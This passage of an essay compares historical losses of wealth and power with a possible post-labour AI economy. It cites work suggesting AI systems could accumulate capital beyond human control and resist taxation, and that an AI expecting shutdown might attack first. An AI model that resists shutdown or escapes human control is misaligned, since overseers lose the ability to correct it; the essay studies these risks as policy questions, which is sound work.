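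They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the corporate share rose towards those levels, it would show that the curse was taking hold. But Norway is also their main example of a country that escaped, so the measure shows how little a government depends on its people, not how badly it treats them.

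Oil strengthened rulers once they had taken the profits from foreign companies in the nationalisations of the 1970s, but the profits from AI might stay with private firms. If the state then relied on those firms for revenue, they would, by Tilly's argument, gain the bargaining power that taxpayers had lost. Ordinary people would still be weaker, but their rulers might be too. A tax on AI passed in advance, as *Token Taxes* recommends, would secure money for the public but also make the state more dependent on AI companies.

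Drago and Laine see two ways out: strong democratic institutions and an economy that keeps people productive. They do not count on rulers' fear of revolt, which Eibl and Hertog emphasise, because a ruler who has bought off a threat can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and drones could make revolt hopeless. The reasoning is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and Oman's welfare state has lasted over half a century.

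In a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the essays leave out the risk of human extinction. The reply was that they were written mainly for a different audience, and that their case for safety research requires only that the risks be catastrophic. Carvalho shares the essays' concern that AI could concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions, but calls this a tail risk, meaning an outcome that is unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention. Drago and Laine treat it as the default outcome. The record of oil states supports a view between these two, since most of the harm fell on countries whose institutions were already weak.

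### What a state needs people for

Kulveit and colleagues also use rentier states as a precedent, but they think revenue is only one of the reasons a government depends on its people. States need soldiers and police, who come from the population and may refuse orders. They also need officials and judges, who use discretion when they apply the law. Even routine tasks such as collecting taxes depend on most people complying without force. AI could replace people in all of these roles, whereas oil mainly replaces the taxes they pay.

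The Arab uprisings of 2011 show why the loyalty of security forces matters. In Tunisia and Egypt, armies drawn from the population declined to crush the protests, and both presidents fell. In Bahrain, which had fewer than 600,000 citizens, more than 100,000 people joined the protests, but the monarchy survived. The government relied on police forces that included many recruits from Pakistan, Jordan and elsewhere, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent troops and police. Other differences between these countries also mattered, but a ruler with machine soldiers would have even less need to worry that they would side with protesters.

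According to Kulveit and colleagues, people could begin to lose influence while government seems to be improving. Crime might fall and services get faster as officials handed more decisions to AI. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones, and citizens would struggle to challenge decisions they could not understand. In the extreme case, the state would pursue its own survival and treat people as a nuisance or a security risk.

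If machines take people's wages, the most obvious remedy is for the state to tax the machines' owners and give everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the danger from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kuwait's citizenship revocations show how much power that dependence gives a government. Alaska's experience is more encouraging about the state, since residents could still vote out the politicians who cut their dividends, but the cuts show that the income itself was not secure.

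### Competition among states

A government that wants to protect its citizens may face rivals that do not. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined this pressure in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), and MacInnes presented related work with Dafoe at a workshop in July 2025. As Schaeffer (2025) summarises the argument in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies, so competition between states is a form of group selection. A technology that looks harmless can make people worse off if it gives an advantage to institutions that treat them badly.

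A hypothetical example shows how automation could turn treating citizens well from an advantage into a disadvantage. Suppose one state spends a fifth of its output on schools, health care and courts, and a harsher rival spends nothing on them. While people do the work, these services raise output by 30%, so the first state has $1.3 \times 0.8 = 1.04$ units left for every unit its rival has, which makes it slightly stronger. Once machines do the work, the services add nothing to output, and the first state has only 0.8 units left for every unit its rival has. The rival could spend the difference on weapons or more machines.

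The handicap would shrink if the economy grew faster than the cost of looking after people. After tenfold growth, the same services at the same cost would take up 2% of output instead of 20%. States also survive for reasons other than strength, such as allies, geography and nuclear weapons. Schaeffer, who attended the talk, could not tell whether it was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The talk's premises are close to truisms, but its conclusion depends on how fierce the competition is and how much decent treatment costs.

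Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, replied in the next talk. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he used evolutionary game theory, which studies which strategies survive when successful ones spread, to argue that an equilibrium can preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

A standard repeated game shows how such an equilibrium is possible. Each year, two states choose whether to protect their citizens or to cut welfare and gain an edge. Each values a year in which both protect their citizens at $R$ and a year in which both cut at $P$. A state that cuts alone gets $T$, with $T > R > P$. If each state protects its citizens until the other cuts, and cuts forever afterwards, neither gains by cutting first as long as

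$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

where $\delta$ is the value of next year relative to this one. With $R = 3$, $T = 4$ and $P = 2$, the states need only value next year at half of this year. If the first to cut gained an enormous advantage, say $T = 20$, $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.94. If it could conquer its rival at once, the threat of retaliation would be empty.

Restraint is harder to sustain among many states. If each government had a 5% chance a year of abandoning restraint for domestic reasons, two states would have a 36% chance of both holding out for ten years, and twenty states would have less than a one in 20,000 chance of all doing so. A world in which only the United States and China had the most advanced AI might come close to Patell's condition, but other countries could catch up. The equilibrium also requires governments to value their citizens' welfare. Otherwise $P$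 would be no worse for them than $R$, and they would have no reason to hold back.

Competition has sometimes helped people who live on oil money. When Kuwait became independent in 1961, Iraq claimed it, and the political scientist Michael Herb thinks this threat helped persuade the emir to accept a strong parliament. Iraq invaded in 1990, four years after the emir had suspended the assembly. Because of oil, the exiled rulers did not need their subjects' taxes, but they did need their support to show the world that they were the legitimate government. At a meeting in Saudi Arabia that October, they promised to restore the constitution, and Kuwaitis elected a new assembly in 1992.

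## Elites whose descendants recovered, and one whose descendants did not

Kuwaitis twice regained an elected assembly after an emir suspended it. Some groups have recovered from much greater losses, so looking only at groups that declined would make every loss seem permanent. The descendants of American slaveholders and Chinese landlords were doing well again within two generations of their families losing much of their property. The senators of the western Roman Empire disappeared as a class, although historians know less about what became of their families.

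### Slaveholding families after the American Civil War

In 1860 about a fifth of white households in the American South owned slaves, and enslaved people made up around half of the region's wealth, according to *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019). The Civil War of 1861–65 freed nearly four million people, and the government compensated their former owners only in Washington, D.C. By 1870 the wealth of a white Southern household at the 90th percentile had fallen by 75%, equivalent to halving every five years.

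In the version of the study published in 2021, Ager and colleagues traced what happened to the families. The 1860 census recorded every household's wealth in one list and slaveholders in another. The team used names and counties to match about 175,000 of the 422,000 slaveholders across the two lists. They then looked for the same men in 1870, their sons in 1900 and their grandsons in 1940 by name, age and birthplace. This left about 22,000 fathers, 41,000 sons and 14,000 grandsons. Such matching works best for people with unusual names and misses anyone who died before the later census, so the team gave extra weight to the kinds of household that were hardest to match.

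They compared slaveholders who were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. The table shows how far each group was above or below families that had owned one enslaved person.

| People enslaved in 1860 | Fathers' wealth, 1870 | Sons' estimated wealth, 1900 | Grandsons' estimated income, 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | −8% | +1% | +2% |
| 4–5 | −19% | 0% | +2% |
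| 6–8 | −21% | −2% | +2% |
| 9–17 | −33% | −7% | +3% |
| 18 or more | −39% | −12% | −5% |

The gaps for the sons are statistically significant only in the last two rows, and none of the gaps for the grandsons is significant. Ager and colleagues conclude that the sons "almost entirely recovered" and that the grandsons caught up completely. This slightly overstates the recovery of the largest slaveholders' sons, who had closed about 70% of the gap. The 2019 version had reported that the sons recovered fully and the grandsons overtook their peers in schooling and occupation.

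The sons' wealth figures are less certain than their fathers' because no census after 1870 asked everyone about wealth. Ager and colleagues estimated each son's wealth from his occupation and where he lived, so two farmers in the same county count as equally rich even if one owns ten times as much land. This could hide part of a remaining gap. However, they found a similar pattern of losses among the fathers when they estimated the fathers' wealth this way, so the method can detect at least some large differences.

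The slaveholders' descendants regained their rank within the South, but the region stayed well behind the North. The other white Southerners they caught up with had also lost a great deal. Land prices fell by 60% in the main cotton states. Among the richest twentieth of households, Southerners whose surnames were rarely linked to slaveholding had 68% less wealth in 1870 than Northerners who had been equally rich. Their sons' estimated wealth was 41% lower and their grandsons' estimated income 25% lower.

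Historians disagree about whether the planters survived as an elite. C. Vann Woodward thought that no American ruling class had lost its economic basis so completely. He cited a study which found that about 80% of Southern industrialists came from families that had owned no slaves. But about 80% of white households had owned none, so slaveholders' children were about as likely as other whites to become industrialists. Jonathan Wiener followed more than 200 rich planters in western Alabama and found that their families were as likely to stay in the local elite during the 1860s as before. But Brandon Dupont and Joshua Rosenbloom found more turnover among the richest households in the South than in the North. Ager and colleagues' main comparison, between slaveholders and their equally rich neighbours, cannot settle the argument, because it would show no difference if both groups lost their wealth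 to the same extent.

### How the slaveholders' sons caught up

Most planters kept their land because Congress never carried out proposals to divide it among freed people. This helps explain why they did not sink into poverty, but not why the largest slaveholders' sons caught up, because among equally rich households, those with more slaves had less land and other property, and so had less left after the war.

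Ager and colleagues think that family connections are the most likely explanation. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry the daughters of other slaveholders, often from families that had lost less than their own. In an American Economic Association interview, *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War* (2021), Boustan explains that slaveholders had often used enslaved people as collateral for business loans before the war. Afterwards they needed another source of capital to enter new industries such as textiles, and a relative or father-in-law who still had money could provide it. The sociologist Dwight Billings found that more than 60% of textile mill owners in North Carolina came from prominent planter or farming families.

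Part of the case for connections rests on ruling out other explanations. The sons caught up even in towns, where the families they were compared with included merchants and manufacturers, so business talent does not explain their recovery. They also caught up in counties that grew little cotton, where experience of running a plantation was less useful. Their parents did not have noticeably fewer children to share an inheritance.

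The evidence on marriage is indirect. The 1900 census did not name a wife's father, so the team estimated his wealth as the average wealth of fathers whose daughters shared her first name, age and birthplace. The published paper says only that networks "may have aided" the recovery, and this method could not support a much stronger claim.

Planters also used political power, and their recovery depended partly on keeping freed people poor. New state laws let the authorities arrest unemployed Black people for vagrancy, punished employers who hired workers away from a rival, and gave landowners first claim on their tenants' crops. By 1877 white Democrats controlled every Southern state government again, and they later took the vote from most Black men. These laws helped landowners in general, so they better explain why planters survived as a class than why one group caught up with another. Boustan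 estimates that before the war, a white Southerner at the 90th percentile had about 15 times the wealth of the median white Southerner. When she includes the Black population, the ratio is about 300 to 1.

Two other studies that Ager and colleagues cite suggest that money's effects vary by place. Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie found that the sons of winners in Georgia's 1832 land lottery ended up no richer than the sons of losers. In Britain's Cape Colony, however, slaveholders' sons lived shorter lives if their families had received less compensation for the people they had to free.

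### Chinese landlords' grandchildren

China's Communists tried much harder to eliminate an old elite. In the land reform of the late 1940s and early 1950s, they gave every rural family a class label, took the landlords' land and killed perhaps a million or more of them. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, universities closed for years and officials discriminated against people whose families had the wrong label.

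In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), the economist Alberto Alesina and four co-authors compared the descendants of landlords and rich peasants with those of other families, using census data, local archives and a national household survey that recorded family backgrounds. The campaigns succeeded at first, since the old elite's children had little or no economic advantage. But the grandchildren earned about 16% more than other people and had over 11% more years of schooling.

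The families had lost their land, so it could not explain the recovery. Alesina and his co-authors found that families had passed on skills and attitudes, including a stronger belief in hard work, and that kinship networks had survived the revolutions. Timing probably mattered too, because many of the grandchildren began work after China had reopened its universities and introduced market reforms, so education and effort paid much better than they had for their parents. The study could not include families who had been killed or had fled, leaving no descendants in China, so its figures overstate how fully the old elite as a whole recovered.

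### Six centuries of Florentine surnames

Family advantages can apparently last much longer than two generations. Barone and Mocetti (2020), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, linked people in a 1427 tax survey of Florence by surname to people living in the city in 2011. They estimated an earnings elasticity of about 0.04, which means that someone whose ancestors earned twice as much as another person's earns about 3% more today. People whose surnames ranked at the 90th percentile in 1427 earn about 5% more and have about 12% more wealth than those whose surnames ranked at the 10th.

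These gaps are small, but Barone and Mocetti point out that traditional models predict almost none. If each generation kept half of its parents' advantage, about a millionth would remain after twenty generations. Even at 74%, the rate for rich English surnames, only 0.2% would remain. For 4% to remain, each generation would have to keep about 85%. Barone and Mocetti's VoxEU summary of the research, *What's your (sur)name?*, suggests that one reason may be how families get their members into certain elite professions.

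Studies that track surnames can exaggerate how much advantage parents pass on to their children. The sociologist Florencia Torche and the economist Alejandro Corvalan have criticised such studies for confusing differences between groups with what happens inside families. Suppose people with a certain surname have an average advantage of 2 units. One unit comes from the rich district they all live in, and it doesn't fade. The other comes from their parents, and half of it is lost each generation. Their children's average advantage is then 1.5 units, or 75% of the original, even though only half of the unit that came from parents was passed on.

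Another weakness of the Florentine study is that people who share a surname may not be related, so Barone and Mocetti call the modern Florentines "pseudo-descendants". The study also omits families that died out or moved away. If poor families left more often when they did badly, or rich ones when they did well, the result will be wrong by an unknown amount. These criticisms matter less for the main results on slaveholders, which follow individual fathers, sons and grandsons.

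### What happened to the Roman senators

A 2026 essay on AI and class uses Rome to argue that getting rich now will not secure anyone a place in the social order that follows. In its account, Roman senators used slave labour to outcompete small farmers and take over their land. Emperors later tied poor farmers to the estates where they worked. But the soldiers who protected this system eventually replaced the senators, and the essay suggests that AI systems could likewise replace today's rich.

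Historians disagree about whether slave estates drove out most small farmers. The ancient writers Appian and Plutarch said this happened in Italy in the second century BC, and Keith Hopkins developed their account into an influential model in 1978. Nathan Rosenstein disputed it in *Rome at War* (2004). He argued that many families had more sons than a small farm needed, so they could send some to the army without losing the farm, and that land became scarce mainly because the population was growing. Archaeologists have also found many small farms from this period. Slaves certainly worked on large estates that produced wine and olive oil for the market, but this is weak evidence that cheap labour without rights ruined small owners in general.

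The laws that tied tenants to estates came more than four centuries later, from the 330s AD, and were probably meant mainly to make taxes easier to collect. They did not create an underclass that lasted unchanged into the Middle Ages. Chris Wickham has argued that peasants in much of western Europe became more independent after the empire fell, because landowners had become poorer and weaker, and that many did not lose this independence until centuries later.

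The essay's claims about the senators themselves are better supported. Emperors stopped giving them military commands in the third century, so their property depended on armies that other men led. They still stayed extremely rich for a long time. Around 400, the wealthiest families received about 4,000 pounds of gold a year, according to the ancient historian Olympiodorus. Their estates were spread over several provinces, but all of them depended on the same state. When the Vandals took Carthage in 439, many senators lost their African land.

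In Italy, senators kept estates and high offices for about sixty years after the last western emperor to rule there lost his throne in 476. The war of 535–554, in which the emperor in Constantinople reconquered Italy from the Goths, ruined many of them. The last recorded act of the Senate in Rome dates from 603. Wealth had protected senators through a change of rulers but not through a long war and the breakup of the state.

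Some of their families did well under the new kings. In Gaul, many became bishops, because the Church needed educated men who could preach and manage property. Gregory of Tours, who died in 594, claimed that all but five of the earlier bishops of Tours had been his relatives. The Germanic names of later rulers are poor evidence that the old families had gone, though the essay treats them as a sign of it. Lupus, a duke of Roman descent in sixth-century Gaul, had a son with a Germanic name, Romulf. Without hereditary surnames, nobody can say how many medieval nobles had senatorial ancestors, so the disappearance of the class does not prove that its descendants became poor.

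The essay also warns that whoever won control of AI might see other rich people as a threat. It cites the Roman general Sulla, who in 82 BC published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill and whose property the state seized, so wealth could make a person a target. But this was a purge within the elite, and the senatorial order outlasted Sulla by more than six centuries. Sulla barred the victims' sons from public office, but Julius Caesar lifted that ban in 49 BC. The essay accepts that having money is usually better than not having it. Roman history supports its warning that property depends on whoever controls the armed forces, but gives little reason to think that wealth is useless in a transition.

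### Which ways of recovering would still work

Boustan has speculated that if some event destroyed half of the wealth created in Silicon Valley over recent decades, the families who lost it might recover much of it through connections made by marriage and at elite schools and universities. This is plausible as long as such connections lead to careers and businesses, but in a post-labour economy they would lead to few jobs.

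Skills and education would lose most of their value in helping displaced elites recover. The Chinese landlords' grandchildren needed employers who rewarded schooling, former samurai needed a growing state that hired officials, and Gaul's senators needed a Church that appointed educated bishops. Florentine families would also lose their advantage in elite professions unless the law reserved those professions for people.

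A loan from a rich relative would be much less useful too. In the South, someone who borrowed money to open a shop or a mill could earn more than the interest by working hard and running the business well. If machines did all the work and everyone could buy the same investments, the borrower would earn the ordinary return and owe about as much in interest. Gifts and marriages would still help particular families, but only by moving wealth to them from other families.

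Inherited losses would therefore last longer. Ager and colleagues cite an estimate that inheritance accounted for half of all wealth in 1900. They reason that if parents' money mattered only through inheritance, sons would keep about half of their fathers' loss. The sons of the largest slaveholders would then have been about 22% behind their peers, but they were only 12% behind. If people could build up no wealth from work, the fathers' whole 39% gap would pass to the sons and then to the grandsons, unless taxes, transfers or differences in saving, returns or luck changed it.

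Political influence could still help people who had lost their wealth to recover. Southern planters used it to obtain cheap labour, which would be worthless if machines did the work. People could instead press for a share of the income from machines, but only while the government still answered to them.

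## What the cases share and where they differ

In the seven cases, groups took between one year and half a century to lose half of what they had. The figures measure different things, such as land, pay and speakers of a language, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Group | What it held | What made it dispensable or exposed | Halving time | What it kept | What it regained, and how |
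|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British landowners | Most of the largest fortunes; control of Parliament | Industry outgrew farming; more men got the vote | 23 years (share of largest fortunes); 53 years (power to make laws) | Half of large landowners still had much of their core estate in 1980 | Average wealth after inflation, partly through dearer land; no political power |
| Samurai | State stipends; a monopoly of arms and office | A conscript army; a government short of money | 6 years (stipend income); 40 years (senior public posts) | Schooling and a head start in official careers | Elite jobs, through secondary schools and universities; never the stipends |
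| Native Americans | 136 million acres in 1887 | Military defeat; no say in the law | 35 years (land) | 49 million acres | 8% of the loss, mainly through government purchases |
| Māori | Land; a language nearly all of them spoke | War and land courts; later, the need for English at work | 25 years (North Island land); 22 and later 9 years (children speaking Māori) | About 5% of the country; a treaty; seats in Parliament | Speakers, from under 5% of children in 1975 to 20% of all Māori now, through preschools and state support; roughly 1% of the land's value |
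| Handloom weavers | A well-paid manual skill | Easy entry to the trade; the power loom | 11 years (earnings); 9 years (number of weavers) | Very little | Nothing themselves; later workers gained wages, unions and votes |
| Citizens of oil states | Public income and, in some places, a vote | Revenue that does not come from their work | 1 year (Alaska's dividend); overnight (Kuwait's assembly) | Kuwaitis' income; Alaskans' vote and fund | Kuwait's assembly, twice, but the emir has suspended it again |
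| Fallen elites | Enslaved people and land (American South); land (China); land and office (Rome) | War, revolution or the collapse of the state | 5 years (rich white Southerners' wealth); unknown elsewhere | Family connections; in the South, land | High incomes within two generations in the South and China; no known recovery in Rome |

### Competition, state decisions and conquest

The three fastest losses of income or wealth were those of Alaska's dividend, the samurai's stipends and the slaveholders' wealth, all of which depended on legal claims that a government could cancel. Competition and conquest usually worked more slowly, because rivals needed decades to outgrow the landowners, and settlers needed surveys, titles and buyers before they could take over land. The weavers lost to competition much faster than the landowners did, because all they had to sell was a skill that anyone could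 learn.

People who expect to live on their investments would depend on the government to uphold their property rights, because most modern wealth consists of legal claims such as shares, bonds and pension rights. Unlike a landowner, who could at least go on living on his estate, a shareholder has only an entry in a register. In a post-labour economy, a government that no longer needed its citizens could cancel their income far faster than any competitor could outgrow them.

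Most of the cases have more than one cause. Competition ended the landowners' lead, and inheritance taxes then reduced what they had left. Conquest subjected Native Americans and Māori to laws they had not written, and they lost much of their land through those laws.

Market selection explains how industrialists overtook the landowners and what happened to the samurai's bonds, since many families could not live on the interest and had to spend the principal. It does not explain the cut in the stipends, emancipation, the opening of reservations to settlers or the closure of Kuwait's assembly. The weavers differ in that they lost the value of their work rather than a share of wealth. In that respect, their case is the closest to the start of a post-labour economy.

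The decline of the Māori language fits cultural selection best, because each family that switched to English made Māori less useful to other families. Cultural selection may also explain why rich industrial families took up gentlemanly leisure, which probably slowed the growth of their fortunes. In both cases people did the copying, so neither shows a culture spreading because it suited machines.

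### Whether wealth, power or culture goes first

The groups did not all lose wealth and political power in the same order, or lose both. British landowners lost their lead in wealth about ten years before they lost control of the House of Commons. Native Americans lost power first, then most of their remaining land. Kuwaitis lost their assembly but kept their incomes. Southern planters lost a war and much of their wealth, but regained control of their states within about twelve years, which helped them rebuild their fortunes.

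Whether wealth or power shifts first seems to depend on how the rivals compete. When both sides obey the same laws, as the landowners and industrialists did, wealth can shift first and bring power with it. A side that can use force or issue decrees can take power first and then rewrite the rules of property. In a post-labour economy, wealth could shift first, and its new owners could then use it to gain control of the state and rewrite those rules.

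Culture is harder to place because it is well measured only in the Māori case. Most Māori still spoke their language after they had lost most of their land, because families passed it on at home, out of reach of the new economy. People who talk to AI systems every day would have less of that protection, so for them culture may not hold out longest.

Influence in one area can protect or undermine people's influence in the others. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. They also warn that remedies in one area can shift the danger to another. If a state protected people from manipulative machine-made culture, it would gain power over what they read and believe. Making the state answer more directly to its citizens would leave it more exposed to whatever had manipulated them.

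Human influence could decline first in any of the three, so watching only wages would be unwise. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, how much AI systems spend without supervision, how much popular culture they produce, and how complex laws have become. Several of these measures could change while household incomes are still rising.

### What recovery relied on

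Paid work was the most common route back, and a post-labour economy would close it to nearly everyone.

People could still vote after their labour lost its value, but votes have worked best when voters also had other leverage. British workers could also strike, and their government needed soldiers. Alaskans had only the vote, which did not protect their dividend. Kuwaitis regained their assembly in 1992 partly because their rulers, while in exile, had needed their support against Iraq. A government that could rely on machines for its soldiers and revenue would seldom need such help.

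Courts helped when the law was already on a group's side and the government was willing to obey. They recognised the Creek reservation and supported the campaign for Māori broadcasting, but the US Supreme Court let Congress break its treaty with the Kiowa. Even successful claimants mostly received money or recognition instead of land. Courts could survive the loss of paid work, provided people could still understand the law and somebody enforced the judgments.

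Sympathy from the stronger group mattered more than most accounts suggest. Many non-Māori New Zealanders supported the Māori language, and a conservation group helped the Yurok recover land. If the stronger group in a post-labour economy were the human owners of machines, appeals to sympathy might work again. If it were AI systems, their sympathy would depend on how developers had trained them. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, has proposed creating large collections of examples in which AI systems act on good values, so that later models learn from them. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, he compared this to telling children moral fables.

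Property that a group owned collectively and could not easily sell would also still help its owners if they had no paid work. The Osage still hold most of their headrights, and the Ngāi Tahu tribe has built up a large fund. Of the things that helped in the seven cases, such property depends least on its owners being useful to anyone, although it still depends on a state that respects ownership.

### How far the comparison holds

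Seven cases are too few to establish a statistical law, and they were not chosen at random. Most are included because the group lost a great deal, and the slaveholders and Chinese landlords are included because their descendants recovered. The cases are also not independent, since several were part of the industrial expansion of the nineteenth century. People enslaved in the American South grew much of the cotton woven in Lancashire, and the cheap American wheat that lowered British rents grew on land that had once belonged to Native American tribes.

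Growth in the historical cases was also far slower than the growth many people expect after full automation. Britain's economy grew by roughly 2% a year for much of the nineteenth century, doubling about every 35 years. Landowners' average wealth halved relative to merchants' in about the same time. If such shifts keep pace with growth, the same halving would take under three years in an economy growing at 30% a year. The loss of things that parents pass on to their children, such as languages, would not speed up in this way unless machines took over passing them on.

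In every case, the winners and losers were all people, and they shared basic needs and sometimes relatives. AI systems would lack these ties to humans, so people who lost out to them would fare worse than these cases suggest.

People today also start from a stronger position than most of the groups in the table, because they control the law, the state and nearly all capital. British landowners did too, but they were a small minority and the rest of the population could strike and riot, whereas AI systems have no vote and own nothing. The Māori of 1840 are a more worrying comparison, because they had almost all the land and vastly outnumbered the settlers, yet within about twenty years the two populations were equal in size. Being in charge at the start protects people less when newcomers can multiply quickly.

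In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection to forecasts of gradual decline. Jedlička argues that scenarios such as Kulveit and colleagues' include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, so they show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. People act on what they expect. For example, customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of AI could therefore cause political upheaval before AI has changed much. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", and treats historical analogies mainly as aids to thinking.

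The cases partly support him. Samurai rebelled, Chartists petitioned and Māori students started a campaign that changed the law, so a forecast that leaves out resistance is incomplete. Resistance makes the course of events less predictable, but it doesn't make a good outcome likely. The samurai and the Chartists failed, and the groups that succeeded usually had something the other side needed or could hold it to a promise.

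However, people today have the advantage of expecting the change. Weavers in 1806 had no forecast of the next thirty years, whereas the prospect of mass automation is now an ordinary political topic. In one survey, 69% of American respondents supported making AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Sharing the ownership of capital

David Duvenaud thinks history helps people reason concretely about the future. But after a workshop in July 2025, he said nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path to a future where human interests are respected once machines can do everything. Each existing proposal protects one part of people's position.

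Many economists start with ownership. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a simple model to explain why:

$$Y = F\big(K,\,G(H, AI)\big)$$

Output requires physical capital, which includes computers and robots, and either human thought or AI software to direct it. As long as some essential tasks need people, human work stays scarce and earns a large share of income. Once software can do every task, it can spread to all the available hardware, and hardware becomes the scarce input. Hardware's share of income then rises towards 100%, while the shares going to wages and software fall towards zero. In the long run, people's income depends on whether they own the machines or receive a share of the income from them.

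One response is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in productive assets. Growiec and colleagues insist that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality. The cases support restricting sales. Samurai who could sell their bonds soon lost them, and so did many Native American families with full title to their allotments, while the Osage kept about three-quarters of the headrights they could not freely sell. Restrictions on sale made trust land hard to borrow against, but this would matter less to people who had no business to start.

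A basic income paid from a tax on capital could produce the same incomes as shared ownership, but it would be easier to erode because it would not grow automatically with the capital, as an ownership stake does. Owners would have a reason to hide their capital, move it abroad or lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than their profits. If capital income grew by 10% a year and the payment by 2%, the payment would fall to half its original share of capital income in about nine years. Japan's government did something similar when it replaced stipends calculated in rice with fixed sums of money.

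Public funds are the version closest to current politics. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the US government take a half stake in the major AI companies, which Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, describes as a $7 trillion portfolio. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has called for a national AI dividend fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends", the political benefits they bring in addition to financial returns.

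The main objection, which Kimball (2026) raises in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, is that the plan would give the state major control over these companies and a reason to make sure they never fail. The companies might welcome that. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that depended on AI profits would also start to resemble an oil state.

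Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as models, but Cameron replies that AI companies are very different from the industries that paid for those funds. Unlike an AI company, an oil field cannot move abroad. Alaska's experience suggests that the law needs to protect a fund's payments as well as the money it holds. The Osage case shows that owners need to be able to dismiss whoever manages their assets.

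Sharing ownership among people would not by itself preserve their share of the whole economy. Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual" economy in which independent AI systems accumulate capital alongside people. In such an economy, inequality among people might fall even as their combined share of capital shrank towards zero. To keep their share from shrinking, people would also have to tax or restrain the AI systems' wealth.

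### Taxing consumption, then machines

Most governments rely heavily on taxing wages, so they could lose revenue just as more people needed support. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend different taxes for two stages. In the first, machines do the work but people are still the main consumers, and the government taxes what people buy. A constant consumption tax at a rate $\tau$ has the same effect as a levy of

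$$\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}$$

on both wages and the wealth people already have. A tax of 25%, for example, takes a fifth of the buying power of both. It does not discourage saving, because it takes the same fraction whether people spend now or later.

That advantage becomes a weakness if the aim is to preserve people's share of wealth. An owner who reinvests everything pays no consumption tax, so the tax does not slow the fastest-growing fortunes. Trammell and Patel therefore prefer to tax capital. The disagreement is partly about aims, since a consumption tax can pay for a decent income while control of the economy continues to shift.

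In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, independent AI systems use much of the economy's output for their own purposes. Taxes on human consumption then raise too little, and the government has to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing stock, such as a forest. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. If the capital would grow by 10% a year untaxed, then under a 4% tax both the capital and the revenue grow by 6% a year. An 8% tax would raise twice as much at first, but growth would fall to 2%, and after about 17 years annual revenue would be lower than under the 4% tax.

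In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), Harvard Business School economist Matthew Weinzierl asks why AI systems beyond human control would allow people to tax them. Korinek and Lockwood's answer covers the best tax rate but not how to collect the tax. Like the samurai's stipends, income from such a tax would last only as long as the government was able and willing to pay it. Weinzierl is much less worried if people are still in charge, because governments already tax consumption and capital, and taxing the winners could make the system seem more legitimate.

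There is also disagreement about when governments should act. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, considers the threat to tax revenue overstated and advises governments not to change their tax systems on the assumption that wages will decline. AI has contributed little to the fall in the labour share so far, so a complete overhaul now would be premature. Public stakes in AI companies are easier to justify in advance because, as Korinek and Lockwood point out, they work like insurance, paying a great deal if AI transforms the economy and only modest returns if it does not.

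### Keeping AI systems from owning property

People's combined share of wealth can fall only if something other than a person comes to own or control it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose, among other measures, limits on AI ownership and independence and human oversight of important decisions. Some American legislators are already pursuing similar limits. Since 2022, they have introduced bills in twelve states to deny AI systems legal personhood, declare that they are not conscious, or both, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Four of these bills have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

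Ohio's bill shows how such a limit could work. As introduced in 2025, it would stop an AI system from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager, and any assets connected with the system would belong to the person responsible for it (Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). This would stop machines from openly owning assets, but a company could still have a human director who approved whatever its AI recommended, in which case people would legally own the wealth without controlling it.

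These bills respond mainly to religious beliefs and to worries about child safety and liability, so they were not designed to protect people's share of wealth. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) calls such laws premature and too categorical. A law could avoid part of that criticism by limiting what AI systems may own without declaring whether they are conscious.

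A deeper objection is that a ban could make conflict more likely. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that, under present law, an AI system whose goals differ from its owner's expects the owner to shut it down or reprogram it, so it has little to lose by attacking first. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can, so that each side would gain more from continued trade than from destroying the other.

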